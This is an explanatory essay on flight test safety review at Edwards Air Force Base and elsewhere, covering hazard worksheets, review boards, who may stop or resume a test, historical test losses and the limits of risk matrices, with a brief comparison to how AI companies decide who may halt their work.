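# Hazard analysis, safety review boards and the authority to stop a flight test

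## How a flight test is approved and who can stop it

In a flight test safety review, people outside the test team examine the dangers of a planned flight before a crew flies it. Military test centers, NASA, aircraft manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, all have some version of this review. The reviewers consider what could go wrong and what the team plans to do about it, and an official then decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Once the aircraft is in the air, other people, most of them members of the test team, make the decisions and can end the test by radio.

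The review matters most when a team wants to fly an aircraft in conditions it has not flown in before. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and angles to the airflow within which it can fly safely. A new design starts with only a small part of that range proven, and envelope expansion enlarges the proven part step by step. The crew flies slightly faster, higher or slower than anyone has flown the aircraft before, and engineers compare the measurements with their predictions. If the two agree, the crew takes the next step.

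### One flight from plan to debriefing

Suppose a new twin-engine jet has flown at up to 400 knots, and its test team of a project pilot, several engineers and a manager wants to reach 450. In this example, the team follows the steps that the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing uses at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The team worries most about flutter, a vibration of the wing or tail that draws energy from the passing air and can grow within seconds until the structure breaks.

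The test team begins with a test plan, which sets out what they want to learn and how. A test point is a planned condition and the maneuver the pilot will fly there. At the first test point, the pilot might hold 410 knots at 20,000 feet and tap the controls sharply while the engineers watch how quickly the shaking dies away. The next test point would repeat this at 420 knots, and so on up to 450.

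Technical reviewers read this plan first, to check whether the method is sound and will yield the data the team needs. Safety reviewers read it second so that they can look for dangers in the test as the crew will fly it, as Demsher explains in *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (2025). A team that changes its method after the safety review may create dangers that no reviewer has considered.

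Meanwhile the team writes a safety plan. The Air Force Test Center (2022), the wing's parent organization, defines a hazard as a condition that can cause harm and a mishap as the unplanned event in which the harm happens. Flutter, for example, is a hazard that can lead to a mishap such as the tail coming off. For each hazard, the team fills in a worksheet called a test hazard analysis, which lists the hazard's causes, its possible effect, the preventive measures and the emergency actions.

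The worksheet is based on the idea that an accident is a chain from cause to hazard to mishap, which the team can break in two places. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process*, an older description of the Edwards system, explains that preventive measures break the link between the causes and the hazard, and emergency actions break the link between the hazard and the mishap. For the jet, a cause might be a tail that is less stiff than in the engineers' model, or a pilot who overshoots the planned speed. Increasing speed in small steps is a preventive measure. If flutter starts anyway, the emergency action is to close the throttles and slow down.

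The worksheets leave out the ordinary dangers of flying to keep attention on those specific to the test. Every aircraft can hit a bird, so a bird strike is listed only if the test makes one more likely than normal flying would.

The residual risk is the risk that remains with all the precautions in place. It can't be zero here, because the purpose of the flight is to test whether the flutter prediction is right.

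The safety plan then goes to a safety review board. Its members come from outside the project and include at least an engineer who knows the discipline, someone with experience of operating similar tests, and a chair. They go through the documents with the project's pilot and engineers, ask what the team may have missed, suggest changes and judge the residual risk, for which Edwards has a standard matrix. They then recommend whether to fly. A board might urge this team to stop at 430 knots and spend a day studying the data before going faster. The team can decline, because board members, in Demsher's words, "cannot force specific content into the test package".

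An approving official decides whether the test goes ahead. The Air Force calls this person the test execution authority, a commander who must be more senior for riskier tests. The official reads the board's summary, including any serious disagreement, and signs or refuses to sign. Signing means that the official accepts the residual risk and permits the test. Even if the board advises against the test, the official decides whether the risk is intolerable.

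The Air Force Test Center stresses that the signature does not prove the flight is safe. It asks everyone involved to keep looking, during both planning and testing, for hazards that the review missed.

Before the flight, the engineers turn the approved plan into test cards, the step-by-step instructions that the crew and the control room follow. The card for the 430-knot test gives the starting speed and altitude, the maneuver, the limits at which the pilot must break off, and the way to recover. It also lists go/no-go criteria, the conditions that must hold for the test to start or continue, such as every vibration sensor on the tail working. At the briefing, the team reviews the cards, hazards and criteria together so that nobody has to decide during the flight how to respond to a failed sensor.

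During a flight test, the pilot flies the maneuvers and a test conductor runs the test, usually from a control room on the ground. The test conductor is an engineer and the main voice the pilot hears. Other engineers in the room each watch a particular set of measurements, and a test director supervises the room. After each test point, the engineers say whether the data look right, and the conductor clears the pilot for the next one. A chase aircraft flies alongside. Its pilot watches for other traffic, inspects the jet between test points and helps in an emergency. The chase pilot can see a loose panel or a fluid leak that no sensor on the jet would detect.

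Suppose that at 430 knots the tail shakes for twice as long as the engineers predicted. The engineer watching that trace tells the test conductor, who tells the pilot to stop. Edwards Air Force Base's *Test Control and Conduct* (2019) allows the pilot, the test conductor and the test director each to end a test point for safety reasons. If the situation is becoming dangerous, the call is "knock-it-off", which requires every aircraft in the test, including the chase aircraft, to stop maneuvering and return to safe flight.

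After the jet lands, the team holds a debriefing. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021) includes a checklist that shows roughly what a good debriefing covers: whether the aircraft approached or exceeded any limit, whether the steps were small enough, whether the risk rating was accurate, and what happened that raised questions nobody adequately answered. A tail that shakes for twice the predicted time is an example of the last item.

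At Edwards it may also count as an unexpected test event, which puts the affected test points on hold. The team consults a safety officer from outside the project, who confirms or rejects that label. If the officer confirms it, the team must describe what happened, give the cause as far as it is known and propose a way forward. Unrelated test points can continue if the team and the officer agree. The faster flutter points stay on hold until the approving official, or someone more senior, lets them resume.

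Some organizations pause a test program for review even when nothing has gone wrong. Armstrong Flight Research Center's *Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review, Independent Review, Technical Brief, and Mini-Tech Brief*, a guide for NASA projects at Edwards with an expiry date of September 2023, describes the usual pattern. A team expands the envelope on the first flight of a series, uses the remaining flights to fill in data, and briefs the center's senior staff before expanding the envelope again. The stated purpose is to give people time to study the data without feeling rushed into the next flight.

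### Five powers

The story of the jet contains five separate powers, and different people can hold each of them.

| Power | What it allows | Who holds it on the imagined flight |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a hazard | Telling others that something may cause harm | Anyone on the team, in the control room, in the chase aircraft or on the board |
| Review | Examining the plan and its precautions, judging the residual risk and advising | Technical reviewers and the safety review board |
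| Approve | Accepting the residual risk and permitting the test | The approving official |
| Stop | Ending a test point or the whole flight | Pilot, test conductor and test director |
| Resume | Lifting a hold after a safety concern | The approving official or someone more senior |

The power to raise a hazard is different from the power to stop a test, although in a well-run control room one leads to the other within seconds. At Edwards Air Force Base, any member of the aircrew or control room may recommend to the test conductor that a test point end. The FAA goes further for its certification tests and lets any ground or flight crewmember stop the testing at any time if they judge the risk of continuing unacceptable. An engineer at Edwards has to persuade somebody first, possibly in a second or two. Limits agreed in advance remove much of this need for persuasion, because the test ends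 if the aircraft exceeds one.

The authority to stop a test also doesn't always include the authority to resume it. A pilot who breaks off a test point because the air was too rough for good data can usually try again a few minutes later. After a suspension for safety, the decision to resume goes back from the pilot and the conductor to someone who was not in the middle of the flight. This guards against a crew talking itself into one more attempt. How effective a stop is therefore depends on who can lift it and what that person needs to see first.

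### Why independence and stopping power are separate

The Air Force Test Center considers reviewers independent if they have no vested interest in the test succeeding and were not directly responsible for writing the plan. Reviewers have a vested interest if the outcome would directly affect their finances, professional standing or reputation. Independence is separate from stopping power, which is the ability to prevent or halt a test until someone settles the concern.

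The pilot of the imagined jet can stop the test, at least for the day, but has very little independence. The pilot has helped to plan the test, may have spent years on the program and will share in its success or failure. The safety review board is independent, but the Flight Test Safety Committee says it "only advises the project and the approval authority", so it has almost no power to stop a test. It also isn't in the control room. In Demsher's ideal schedule, the board meets 28 days before testing starts.

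There is a decent case for leaving the board without a veto. The official who signs has to answer for the crew, and might examine the risk less closely if he or she could point to the board's permission. Reviewers may also speak more freely if they know they are only giving advice and can't ground a program. However, the approving official at Edwards sits in the chain of command of the organization that carries out the test, and may want it done as much as the team does. An honest warning from reviewers with no stake in the test then counts only as much as an official with a stake in it allows.

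One person can have both qualities. When a test at Edwards needs a range safety officer, that officer answers to the wing commander and the chief of safety and can cancel or end a mission that threatens people or property. But the officer's job is mainly to protect the public, and someone watching for a jet straying toward a town is poorly placed to judge whether its tail is about to flutter.

### Whom the reviewers answer to

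At a military test center, the reviewers and the approving official usually belong to the same service, and often to the same base, but they are separate from the program office, which manages the aircraft's development. The Air Force Test Center describes its test organizations as providers and the program office as their customer.

The director of NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center at Edwards appoints a review board of senior managers. For riskier projects, the board's chair can form a second panel of experts with no ties to the project, some of them from outside NASA. When the full board reviews a project, it sends its recommendation to the director. A member whose major objection remains unresolved can attach a minority report to the recommendation.

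On a manufacturer's own development flights, its employees typically write and review the hazard analyses, and its managers approve the tests. The company that pays the reviewers also needs to sell the aircraft.

The FAA becomes involved when the company seeks a certificate. FAA managers accept the risk on behalf of the agency's crews, who generally follow the company's own safety process if the agency has accepted it. The FAA can still halt certification testing that it considers unsafe, and the approved risk level determines how much review is required before testing resumes. This gives a body outside the company the power to stop tests, but only during part of an aircraft's test life.

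Safety review boards also differ in who sits on them. An FAA board needs, at a minimum, the person accepting the risk and the FAA flight crew assigned to the project. The agency recommends including people from outside the project but does not require it. At Edwards, the board is made up of people from outside the project.

Accidents are the best evidence of whether these arrangements work. For each accident, we can ask who had seen the hazard beforehand, whether they had a stake in the program, and whether they could have kept the aircraft on the ground until someone dealt with the concern. Independent reviewers needed more authority if they saw the danger but could not stop the test. A veto would have made no difference if they never saw it, and the fault then lies in what the team told them or what they knew to ask. The answers also matter to companies that train frontier AI models, the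 most capable of their time, because these companies have to decide who may halt their work and who may restart it.

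## Test losses of the 1940s and 1950s and the start of formal safety review

Test flying at Edwards Air Force Base killed many people in the late 1940s and 1950s. By 2001, one of the base's test teams had flown for 29 years without a serious accident. The US military adopted formal safety review in between, but it is hard to tell how much review contributed, because the early records are poor and much else about flight testing changed over the same years.

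### Early losses

The year 1948 was especially bad at the base, then named Muroc. *Ad Inexplorata* (1996), an official history by the Air Force Flight Test Center History Office, puts the deaths that year at 13 or more and describes the surviving records as "very incomplete". It doesn't specify whether the figure covers only test flights or also training and other flying.

One accident may account for five of those deaths. On June 5, a Northrop YB-49, a jet bomber shaped like a single large wing, went out of control while its crew was testing how it recovered from a stall. According to the 412th Test Wing's *This week in Edwards history* (2017), the outer wing panels tore off, and three officers and two civilians died. The Air Force renamed the base after one of the officers, Captain Glen Edwards, in 1949.

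The base also housed a research station of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. The station's losses are easier to count. NASA lists five station pilots who died in aircraft accidents over more than six decades, two of them in crashes unrelated to their work. Only one of the five, Howard Lilly, died before 1966. His D-558-1 research jet crashed in May 1948 after an engine failure cut the control cables.

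This list makes the research flights look safer than they were. It leaves out Air Force pilots who died on joint projects, such as Ray Popson in the X-5, and accidents that destroyed an aircraft without killing anyone. In August 1955, an explosion wrecked the X-1A rocket plane 70 seconds before its carrier aircraft was due to release it. Another installment of the 412th Test Wing's *This week in Edwards history* (2017) attributes the explosion to a leather gasket that reacted with liquid oxygen. The pilot escaped unharmed, and the crew dropped the X-1A over the bombing range.

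The Los Angeles Times' *Test Pilots*, which credits Edwards Air Force Base as its source, gives about 55 deaths of military and civilian test pilots there between the late 1940s and the mid-1990s. That total is hard to reconcile with a popular claim that seven test pilots a month died at Edwards during part of 1952. Three months at that rate would mean 21 deaths, more than a third of the total given for almost half a century. The claim may include students or pilots on ordinary flights, or it may be wrong, so it isn't a reliable figure for losses in test flying.

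None of these counts gives an accident rate, because a rate also requires the number of flights or hours flown. At least 47 different aircraft made their first flights at the base during the 1950s, according to the History Office, so part of the toll reflects how many unproven designs the pilots were flying.

### Who approved a dangerous flight

In the official history, the people who decided on a dangerous flight were generally those who wanted it. Bell Aircraft's pilots first showed that the X-1 rocket plane could fly safely at up to Mach 0.8, or eight-tenths of the speed of sound. The military's Engineering Division then decided to give the aircraft to one of its own pilots, Chuck Yeager, to attempt Mach 1. He succeeded in October 1947, on his ninth powered flight.

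By 1953, the Air Force was competing informally with the Navy and the NACA to fly highest and fastest. The NACA pilot Scott Crossfield believed that the Navy's D-558-2 Skyrocket could reach Mach 2, although its designers had not meant it to exceed Mach 1.6. He and the NACA's technicians got a little more thrust from the engine, taped over the cracks between panels and waxed the skin to reduce drag. On November 20, he reached Mach 2.005 in a shallow dive. Three weeks later, Yeager flew the X-1A to Mach 2.44 and nearly lost the aircraft.

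Flying at Edwards was more careful than Crossfield's description of the base as "an Indianapolis without rules" suggests. The History Office describes the research programs as methodical, and Merlin, Bendrick and Holland (2012), in *Breaking the mishap chain*, reject the popular image of test pilots as cowboys, citing their training and education. But in the History Office's account of these record flights, nobody from outside the project reviewed the dangers beforehand.

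Once the aircraft was in the air, the pilot made most of the safety judgments. When the first American jet, the XP-59A, flew in 1942, engineers measured about 20 quantities at most, using a modified fish scale for the force on the control stick. A camera photographed a panel of instruments for study after landing. The X-1 could transmit a limited amount of data by radio. Engineers on the ground could not follow trends during a flight until the X-15, which arrived in 1958. Before that, an engineer who might have recognized a dangerous trend often couldn't see it until the flight was over.

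Merlin and colleagues write that in the early years of aviation people often unfairly blamed accidents on "pilot error", a label that covered many different problems. Investigators might stop once they found that the pilot had made a mistake. The label also drew attention away from whoever had decided that the flight was worth the risk.

Aircraft that the Air Force intended to buy required more paperwork. By 1951, testing had eight phases, run by different organizations and often in different places. In Phase I, the manufacturer showed that the prototype could fly safely. In Phase II, Air Force test pilots checked whether it met the contract and deserved to go into production, and wrote a report. This was a kind of outside review, but mainly of the aircraft as a product.

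The F-100 fighter shows how little power a test pilot's report had to stop production. The manufacturer, North American, declared the aircraft essentially ready for production after Phase I testing. Lieutenant Colonel Pete Everest, who flew the Phase II tests in 1953, found serious stability problems at high speed and recommended substantial changes and a new evaluation before production. Neither North American nor Tactical Air Command, which wanted the fighter, liked his recommendation. The company persuaded the Air Force to bring in a group of operational pilots, who loved the aircraft's performance but had no training in finding stability problems. Officials then ordered it into production.

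Soon after the type entered service in late 1954, four aircraft had broken apart in the air and two pilots had died. More than 70 aircraft had already left the production line, and all of them needed modification. These losses happened in service, but the warning had come from a test. Everest could report the hazard and review the aircraft, but other people had the authority to approve it, and they could look for a second opinion they preferred.

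The History Office says the episode confirms the value of early, independent assessment. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, since Everest was the center's chief of flight test operations. The operational pilots also came from outside the manufacturer but missed the problem, so reviewers need to know what to look for as well as have no stake in the answer.

The F-100's problem was inertia coupling. Fast jets had most of their weight along the fuselage and little in the wings, and in a rapid maneuver that weight could swing the nose up or sideways faster than the tail could straighten it. Inertia coupling had nearly destroyed Yeager's X-1A in 1953, and in 1956 it killed a pilot despite ample warning before the flight.

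That flight was in the X-2, a rocket plane that Everest had taken to Mach 2.87. Wind tunnel studies, simulations and data from Everest's flights suggested that the aircraft would have severe stability problems as it approached Mach 3. According to Thompson's *Flight Research* (2000), the X-2 program was the first to use a simulator for planning flights and training pilots. On September 27, Captain Mel Apt flew the planned profile with great precision and became the first person to exceed Mach 3. Shortly after reaching Mach 3.2, the aircraft tumbled out of control, and Apt died.

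It was Apt's first flight in the X-2. An outside reviewer might well have asked why a pilot new to the aircraft should take it past its known limits. A review would not necessarily have saved him, since a board could have heard the same predictions, noted the danger and recommended the flight anyway.

### The first safety standards

Engineers were already arguing for a different approach when Yeager was preparing to fly the X-1. In a paper of September 1946, William Stieglitz proposed that every aircraft manufacturer should have a safety group as important as its weight or aerodynamics groups. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) treats this paper as a landmark in system safety, the practice of finding hazards and removing or controlling them throughout a system's life, starting with its design. The agency contrasts this with "fly-fix-fly", in which engineers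 correct faults after accidents reveal them.

The Air Force set up a Directorate of Flight Safety Research in 1950, and from 1954 it sponsored conferences where Air Force and industry specialists discussed the safety of particular aircraft systems. In 1958, engineers carried out the first quantitative system safety analysis, for the X-20, a piloted space glider that posed unusual escape and rescue problems. The Air Force canceled the X-20 before it flew.

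The method then got its first system-wide specification in the ballistic missile program. The Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division opened a system safety office in July 1960. The Safety Agency dates the division's specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41, to April 1960, but that is before the office opened, and the exhibit's number suggests 1962. In the fall of 1962, the director of the Minuteman missile program made system safety a contract deliverable. Missile engineers wanted the analysis on paper, probably because a missile has no pilot to notice that something is wrong.

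The Navy's aviation safety center used the missile specification as a model when it pressed for a version covering aircraft in all the services. A general military specification was in force by June 1966. The Department of Defense's *System safety program for systems and associated subsystems and equipment, requirements for* (1969), better known as MIL-STD-882, replaced it on July 15, 1969. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), or MIL-STD-882A, followed on June 28, 1977.

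Flight testers took much of their method from system safety engineering. The Flight Test Safety Committee describes the Edwards review process as "a system safety approach". The Edwards test hazard analysis assigns each hazard a severity category and a probability category, as in system safety engineering. System safety also requires someone with the authority to accept or reject the residual risk, and at Edwards the approving official has that role. The Air Force Test Center still directs its staff to apply system safety principles to every test.

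A system safety program covers an aircraft from design to disposal, while a test review covers only the test. An aircraft with a good safety program can still be put through a badly planned test.

It is uncertain when Edwards first convened a standing safety review board, used a written test hazard analysis, or held a flight readiness review, a meeting at which specialists report whether an aircraft and its team are ready to fly. The standards have firm dates, and the Edwards process in its present form probably came after the early ones, since it uses their method. Less formal reviews may have existed before them.

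### Did formal review reduce the losses?

Without a starting date for the review boards, nobody can cleanly compare losses before and after them. Even with a date, the comparison would be difficult because so many other things improved.

In October 1954, the NACA pilot Joe Walker lost control of the X-3 research aircraft through inertia coupling but managed to recover. The aircraft carried enough instruments for engineers to begin working out what had happened. After more tests with an F-100, they traced the problem to weight distribution and recommended a solution. Designers could use it on the F-100 and could deal with the hazard in later aircraft before flight testing.

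Engineers could look for such problems before a flight with simulators and notice them during one with telemetry, the radio transmission of measurements to the ground. But simulations of the X-2 had shown the danger before Apt's fatal flight, so prediction helps only if someone acts on it. Telemetry also has limits. The X-15 program made 199 flights with a 400-mile chain of tracking stations, and one of its pilots, Michael Adams, still died.

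Better ejection seats should appear in the records as fewer deaths for each aircraft lost, because a seat can save the pilot but not the aircraft. Better design, simulation or review would reduce the number of aircraft lost. A complete list of test accidents, with the number of flights and the fate of each crew, could separate the effect of the seats from that of the other improvements, but the surviving figures for 1948 are far too sparse for this.

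The flying itself also changed. The History Office wrote in 1996 that the fighters of the 1950s had set the basic limits of speed and altitude that fighters still had. Later test teams worked more on electronics, efficiency and agility, and less often flew at speeds that nobody had explored. The Air Force Test Center reported in 2001 that its F-15 test force had flown more than 40,000 hours in 29 years without a serious mishap, but much of that record comes from flying a type that the team already knew well. The XP-59A's whole experimental program in the 1940s also avoided any serious mishap, despite primitive instruments and unreliable engines, but its pilots had an enormous dry lake bed to land on when the engines failed.

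Accident rates are much better documented for military flying in general than for test flying. The Air Force Safety Agency puts the Air Force's rate at more than 10 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s and less than 2 in the late 1980s. Most of these hours were training and operational flying, which test safety boards do not review, so something other than test review must have made flying safer across the Air Force. Test pilots presumably benefited from it too.

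The 1969 standard probably explains only part of this fall, because more than half of the improvement seems to have come by 1975, when most military aircraft were designs from before the standard. *Military Aircraft Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives the rate of the most serious mishaps across all the services as about 4.3 per 100,000 hours in 1975 and 1.5 in 1995. The fleets are different, so the comparison is rough.

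The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions, the F-4, which had no formal system safety program, and the F-14, whose airframe did. Through 1981, the F-4 had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 hours and the F-14 had 5.77, about 40 percent fewer. The Safety Agency itself warns that this does not "prove" the program worked, because the F-14 was also a newer design from a different contractor and flew in different conditions. Even a clear result would apply only to safety in design and would leave open whether a board reviewing test plans prevents crashes.

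Test accidents are still hard to study. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact 25-03* (2025), the contributor Hunter Bloch complains that public accident databases often have no way to pick out flight tests. Successful reviews also produce little evidence that can be counted. Stieglitz described this difficulty in 1946, writing that if no accident happens, it is "impossible to prove that some particular design feature prevented it".

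Individual cases are more persuasive than the rates. The Safety Agency describes an engineer who was examining the PAVE LOW helicopter and found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. The engineer knew that the RF-4C and A-7D jets used the same system and checked with the people responsible for them. The military quickly banned all three aircraft from certain low-level missions until it had corrected the fault. The engineer looked for the hazard before an accident revealed it, and people with the authority to stop the flying did so, whereas nobody stopped Apt's flight even though his program had the warning.

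## How Edwards rates the risk of a test

At Edwards today, a warning like the one about the X-2 would go onto a worksheet, and the safety review board would rate it. The rating combines how bad the accident would be with how likely it is, and it determines how senior the approving commander must be.

The rules are in AFTCI 91-202, an instruction that the Air Force Test Center issued in November 2022. It appears to still be in force. Demsher listed it as current in February 2025. In May 2026, Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a sister organization that mainly tests on the ground, still referred to its own supplement to the instruction in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026).

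### Which hazards need a worksheet

The worksheets list hazards that the Air Force calls "test-unique" and leave out the ordinary dangers of flying. The Air Force Test Center also treats the hazards of a new aircraft's first tests as test-unique, because nobody has yet established what normal operations are for that aircraft. An engine failure might therefore count as test-unique on a prototype, even if it would be an ordinary danger on a fighter with years of service.

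A test-unique hazard gets its own worksheet if it has several causes or a complicated response. For a simple hazard, Demsher instead suggests a general rule that applies to the whole test, such as a limit on crosswind.

### A worksheet filled in

Suppose the twin-engine jet from the flutter test now carries two new fuel tanks under its wings, and the team wants to know how it stalls. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, becomes too steep and it loses much of its lift. At this test point, the pilot slows the jet at 30,000 feet until it stalls and then recovers. The team worries that the jet will go out of control instead. The entries below are invented, but the fields come from the Edwards test hazard analysis.

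| Field | Entry | Link it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The jet goes out of control during a stall | |
| Cause 1 | The tanks disturb the air over the tail more than engineers predicted | |
| Cause 2 | The pilot raises the nose too far | |
| Cause 3 | One tank holds more fuel than the other, so one wing drops first | |
| Effect | The jet crashes and the crew dies | |
| Minimizing procedure for cause 1 | The pilot shall increase the angle of attack by no more than 2 degrees per test point, and the engineers shall check the data before each increase | Cause to hazard |
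| Minimizing procedure for cause 2 | When the angle of attack reaches the limit on the test card, the test conductor shall call for recovery | Cause to hazard |
| Minimizing procedure for cause 3 | Before each stall, the test conductor shall confirm that the tanks are within 100 pounds of each other | Cause to hazard |
| Corrective action 1 | If the jet goes out of control, the pilot shall close the throttles and center the controls | Hazard to mishap |
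| Corrective action 2 | If the jet is still out of control at 20,000 feet, the pilot shall release the spin parachute | Hazard to mishap |
| Corrective action 3 | If the jet is still out of control at 10,000 feet, the crew shall eject | Hazard to mishap, for the crew only |

Each minimizing procedure should address a particular cause or effect, so that a reviewer can look for causes that no procedure on the sheet addresses.

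The wording is deliberately stiff. Demsher recommends "shall" because "will" can sound like a prediction, and warns against phrases such as "if able", which don't reliably require anything. An entry should also name the person who acts and put any condition first, which makes the preflight briefing quicker.

The spin parachute, which pulls the tail back into line behind the jet, belongs on the sheet because the team fitted it for this test. The Air Force Test Center generally leaves out safety features that are part of the aircraft's normal design, such as a flight control system with three independent channels.

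Ejection protects the crew but does not save the jet. Demsher counts it as a precaution against death in this kind of analysis. If engineers found a fault in the ejection seats, the board would therefore have to review the worksheet again, even though nothing about the stall had changed.

### The order of preference among precautions

The Air Force Test Center ranks precautions, starting with those that remove the hazard. A team can remove a hazard by redesigning the test or the aircraft, or by not flying the test. The second choice is a safer method, such as approaching the stall in smaller steps. Safety devices like the spin parachute rank third, followed by warning devices and instruments that someone watches during the flight. Procedures and training rank last, for cases where changing the design or the method is impractical.

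Procedures rank last because people make mistakes. According to Arnold Engineering Development Complex, the probability of human error in safety-critical work is between 0.1 and 10 percent. By this standard, the invented worksheet is weaker than it looks, because only the small steps change the test method. Even the parachute works only if the pilot remembers to release it while the jet is tumbling.

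### Severity and probability

The board first picks one of four severity classes.

| Severity | Injury or damage | Direct cost |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or loss of an aircraft, facility or expensive system | $2.5 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or severe damage | $600,000 to $2.5 million |
| Marginal | Minor injury with lost workdays, or minor damage | $60,000 to $600,000 |
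| Negligible | Superficial injury or less than minor damage | Under $60,000 |

The descriptions take priority over the dollar figures. The board rates the most reasonable credible outcome with all the precautions in place, which may be milder than the worst imaginable outcome. Only direct costs count, so a $5 million flight that returns without its data isn't a $5 million mishap. Losing a small drone is catastrophic only if the loss costs at least $2.5 million.

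The invented jet stays in the catastrophic class even if the ejection seats work perfectly, because losing the aircraft is enough.

The board then chooses one of five probability levels.

| Level | Probability of the mishap | Description |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than 10% | A real likelihood, for example because the test exceeds design limits |
| B | 1% to 10% | Unlikely, but no surprise if it happens |
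| C | 0.1% to 1% | Unlikely, and a surprise if it happens |
| D | One in a million to 0.1% | Highly unlikely, for example because others have done a similar test without problems |
| E | Less than one in a million | So unlikely that the team may assume it will not happen |

These are probabilities of the mishap, so they depend on both the chance that the hazard occurs and the chance that it then leads to the mishap. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the jet goes out of control at some point in the stall tests, and a 1 in 50 chance that the crew then fails to recover it. The chance of losing the jet is 1/50 × 1/50, or 0.04 percent, which is level D. If the chance of failing to recover were 1 in 10 instead, the chance of losing the jet would be 0.2 percent, which is level C.

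The probability also covers the whole period for which the commander accepts the risk. If the 0.04 percent applied to each flight and the team planned five flights, the total would be about 0.2 percent, which is again level C. Arnold Engineering Development Complex considers a hazard probability meaningless unless the analyst specifies an exposure period.

The matrix turns each combination of severity and probability into a risk level.

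| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW |
| B | HIGH | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW |
| C | HIGH | MEDIUM | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE |
| D | MEDIUM | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE |
| E | LOW | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE | NEGLIGIBLE |

At 0.04 percent, the stall hazard is MEDIUM. A team can also rate it without the precautions, to show how much they help.

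One hazard can lead to several outcomes. The jet might recover but bend its wings while pulling out of the dive, which could be a critical mishap at level C. Under 412th Test Wing (2023) rules, the board rates each credible outcome and uses the highest risk level. Both outcomes here are MEDIUM, so the board enters the probability of the more severe one on the worksheet and notes the other in the comments.

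### Adding up the hazards

A test usually has more than one worksheet, and the commander needs a rating for the test as a whole. Suppose a test has ten independent hazards, each with a 0.05 percent chance of destroying the aircraft. Each is at level D and therefore MEDIUM. The chance that none of them destroys the aircraft is 0.9995 to the tenth power, or about 99.5 percent, which leaves a chance of about 0.5 percent that at least one does. This is level C, so the test as a whole is HIGH even though every worksheet is MEDIUM. Three of these hazards would be enough to make the test HIGH, since their combined chance is about 0.15 percent.

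The hazards may not be independent. Two of them might share a cause, such as a faulty airspeed reading, and tend to occur together. The total risk is then less than the sum of the ten risks, but never less than the largest, because adding a second way to crash can't make the first less likely.

Under an Air Force Test Center rule that matches this arithmetic, the overall risk of a test can't be lower than that of its worst single hazard. It can be higher, and the center notes that it often is. The center gives no formula for how much higher, so reviewers consider the precautions, the complexity of the test, their experience with similar tests and the possibility of "unknown unknowns". The board's chair then polls them for their ratings.

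This leaves a lot to the reviewers, but a formula would need a believable probability for every hazard and some idea of how the hazards are related, and a team testing something new rarely has either. A board can at least recognize that ten MEDIUM worksheets mean more risk than one.

Dividing up a test can also hide how its risks add up. The center allows teams to split a large test into smaller safety plans by phase, which makes each plan easier to understand. But five plans with a 0.09 percent chance of a crash each would all be rated MEDIUM, while the program as a whole would have about a 0.45 percent chance. The matrix doesn't combine these risks, so someone has to keep track of the total.

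### What is wrong with risk matrices

Scholars usually criticize risk matrices for having bands that are too wide, relying on subjective probabilities and making rough guesses look precise. All three criticisms apply to Edwards's matrix to some extent.

Level D covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so a test with a 1 in 1,100 chance of killing its crew and one with a 1 in 900,000 chance are both rated MEDIUM. The Air Force Test Center points out that a precaution can cut the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 without changing the rating. The precaution is still worth taking, but a commander who looks only at the rating won't see the reduction.

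The top of the scale is even less informative. Any catastrophic hazard with a probability above 0.1 percent is HIGH, whether the chance of a crash is 1 in 500 or 1 in 2, and one death is in the same severity class as twenty. The scale also has no rating for a risk that nobody should take. At Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a team can't submit an analysis for the complex's own facilities for review if it leaves people at HIGH risk. A similar ban at Edwards would rule out some of the tests that the base exists to do.

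The matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order by expected cost. To decide which boxes should be NEGLIGIBLE, the Air Force Test Center multiplied the cost of a mishap by its probability. By the same calculation, a 50 percent chance of $50,000 in damage has an expected cost of $25,000, and a 0.2 percent chance of $1 million in damage has an expected cost of $2,000. The matrix rates the first LOW and the second MEDIUM. This may well be intentional, since most people would rather have a commander think about rare disasters than frequent minor damage. Arnold describes a similar imbalance in its own matrix as expressing aversion to hazards.

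The probabilities are harder to estimate. A team would need about 3,000 similar tests without a mishap before it could be 95 percent confident that the chance of one was below 0.1 percent per test. Even the X-15 made only 199 flights. Demsher accepts that test programs can rarely calculate meaningful probabilities, and tells reviewers to rely on the descriptions instead. In *Simplifying the Test Hazard Analysis*, a talk about his work on an electric aircraft at Honda, Oxford says his team puts no numbers on probability at all, because it may fly its aircraft for only about a hundred hours and can't calculate them. The team relies on professional judgment and outside reviewers, and he calls the result "squishy".

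Reviewers can also disagree about which description applies. The invented jet has stalled safely many times, which suggests level D, but it has never done so with the new tanks, so a cautious reviewer might choose level C. Arnold would probably choose C too, because its analysts can't rate a mishap below that level if a major precaution depends on a person. For a catastrophic hazard, choosing C instead of D raises the rating from MEDIUM to HIGH.

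Reviewers can also rely too heavily on predictions. The Air Force Test Center says a test point need not count as elevated risk (MEDIUM or HIGH) if analysis clearly shows the aircraft will stay well within acceptable limits, especially if other tests have validated the model. That is reasonable for a well-understood aircraft, but engineers often fly a test to find out whether their model is right, and an error in the model could then make the test look safer than it is.

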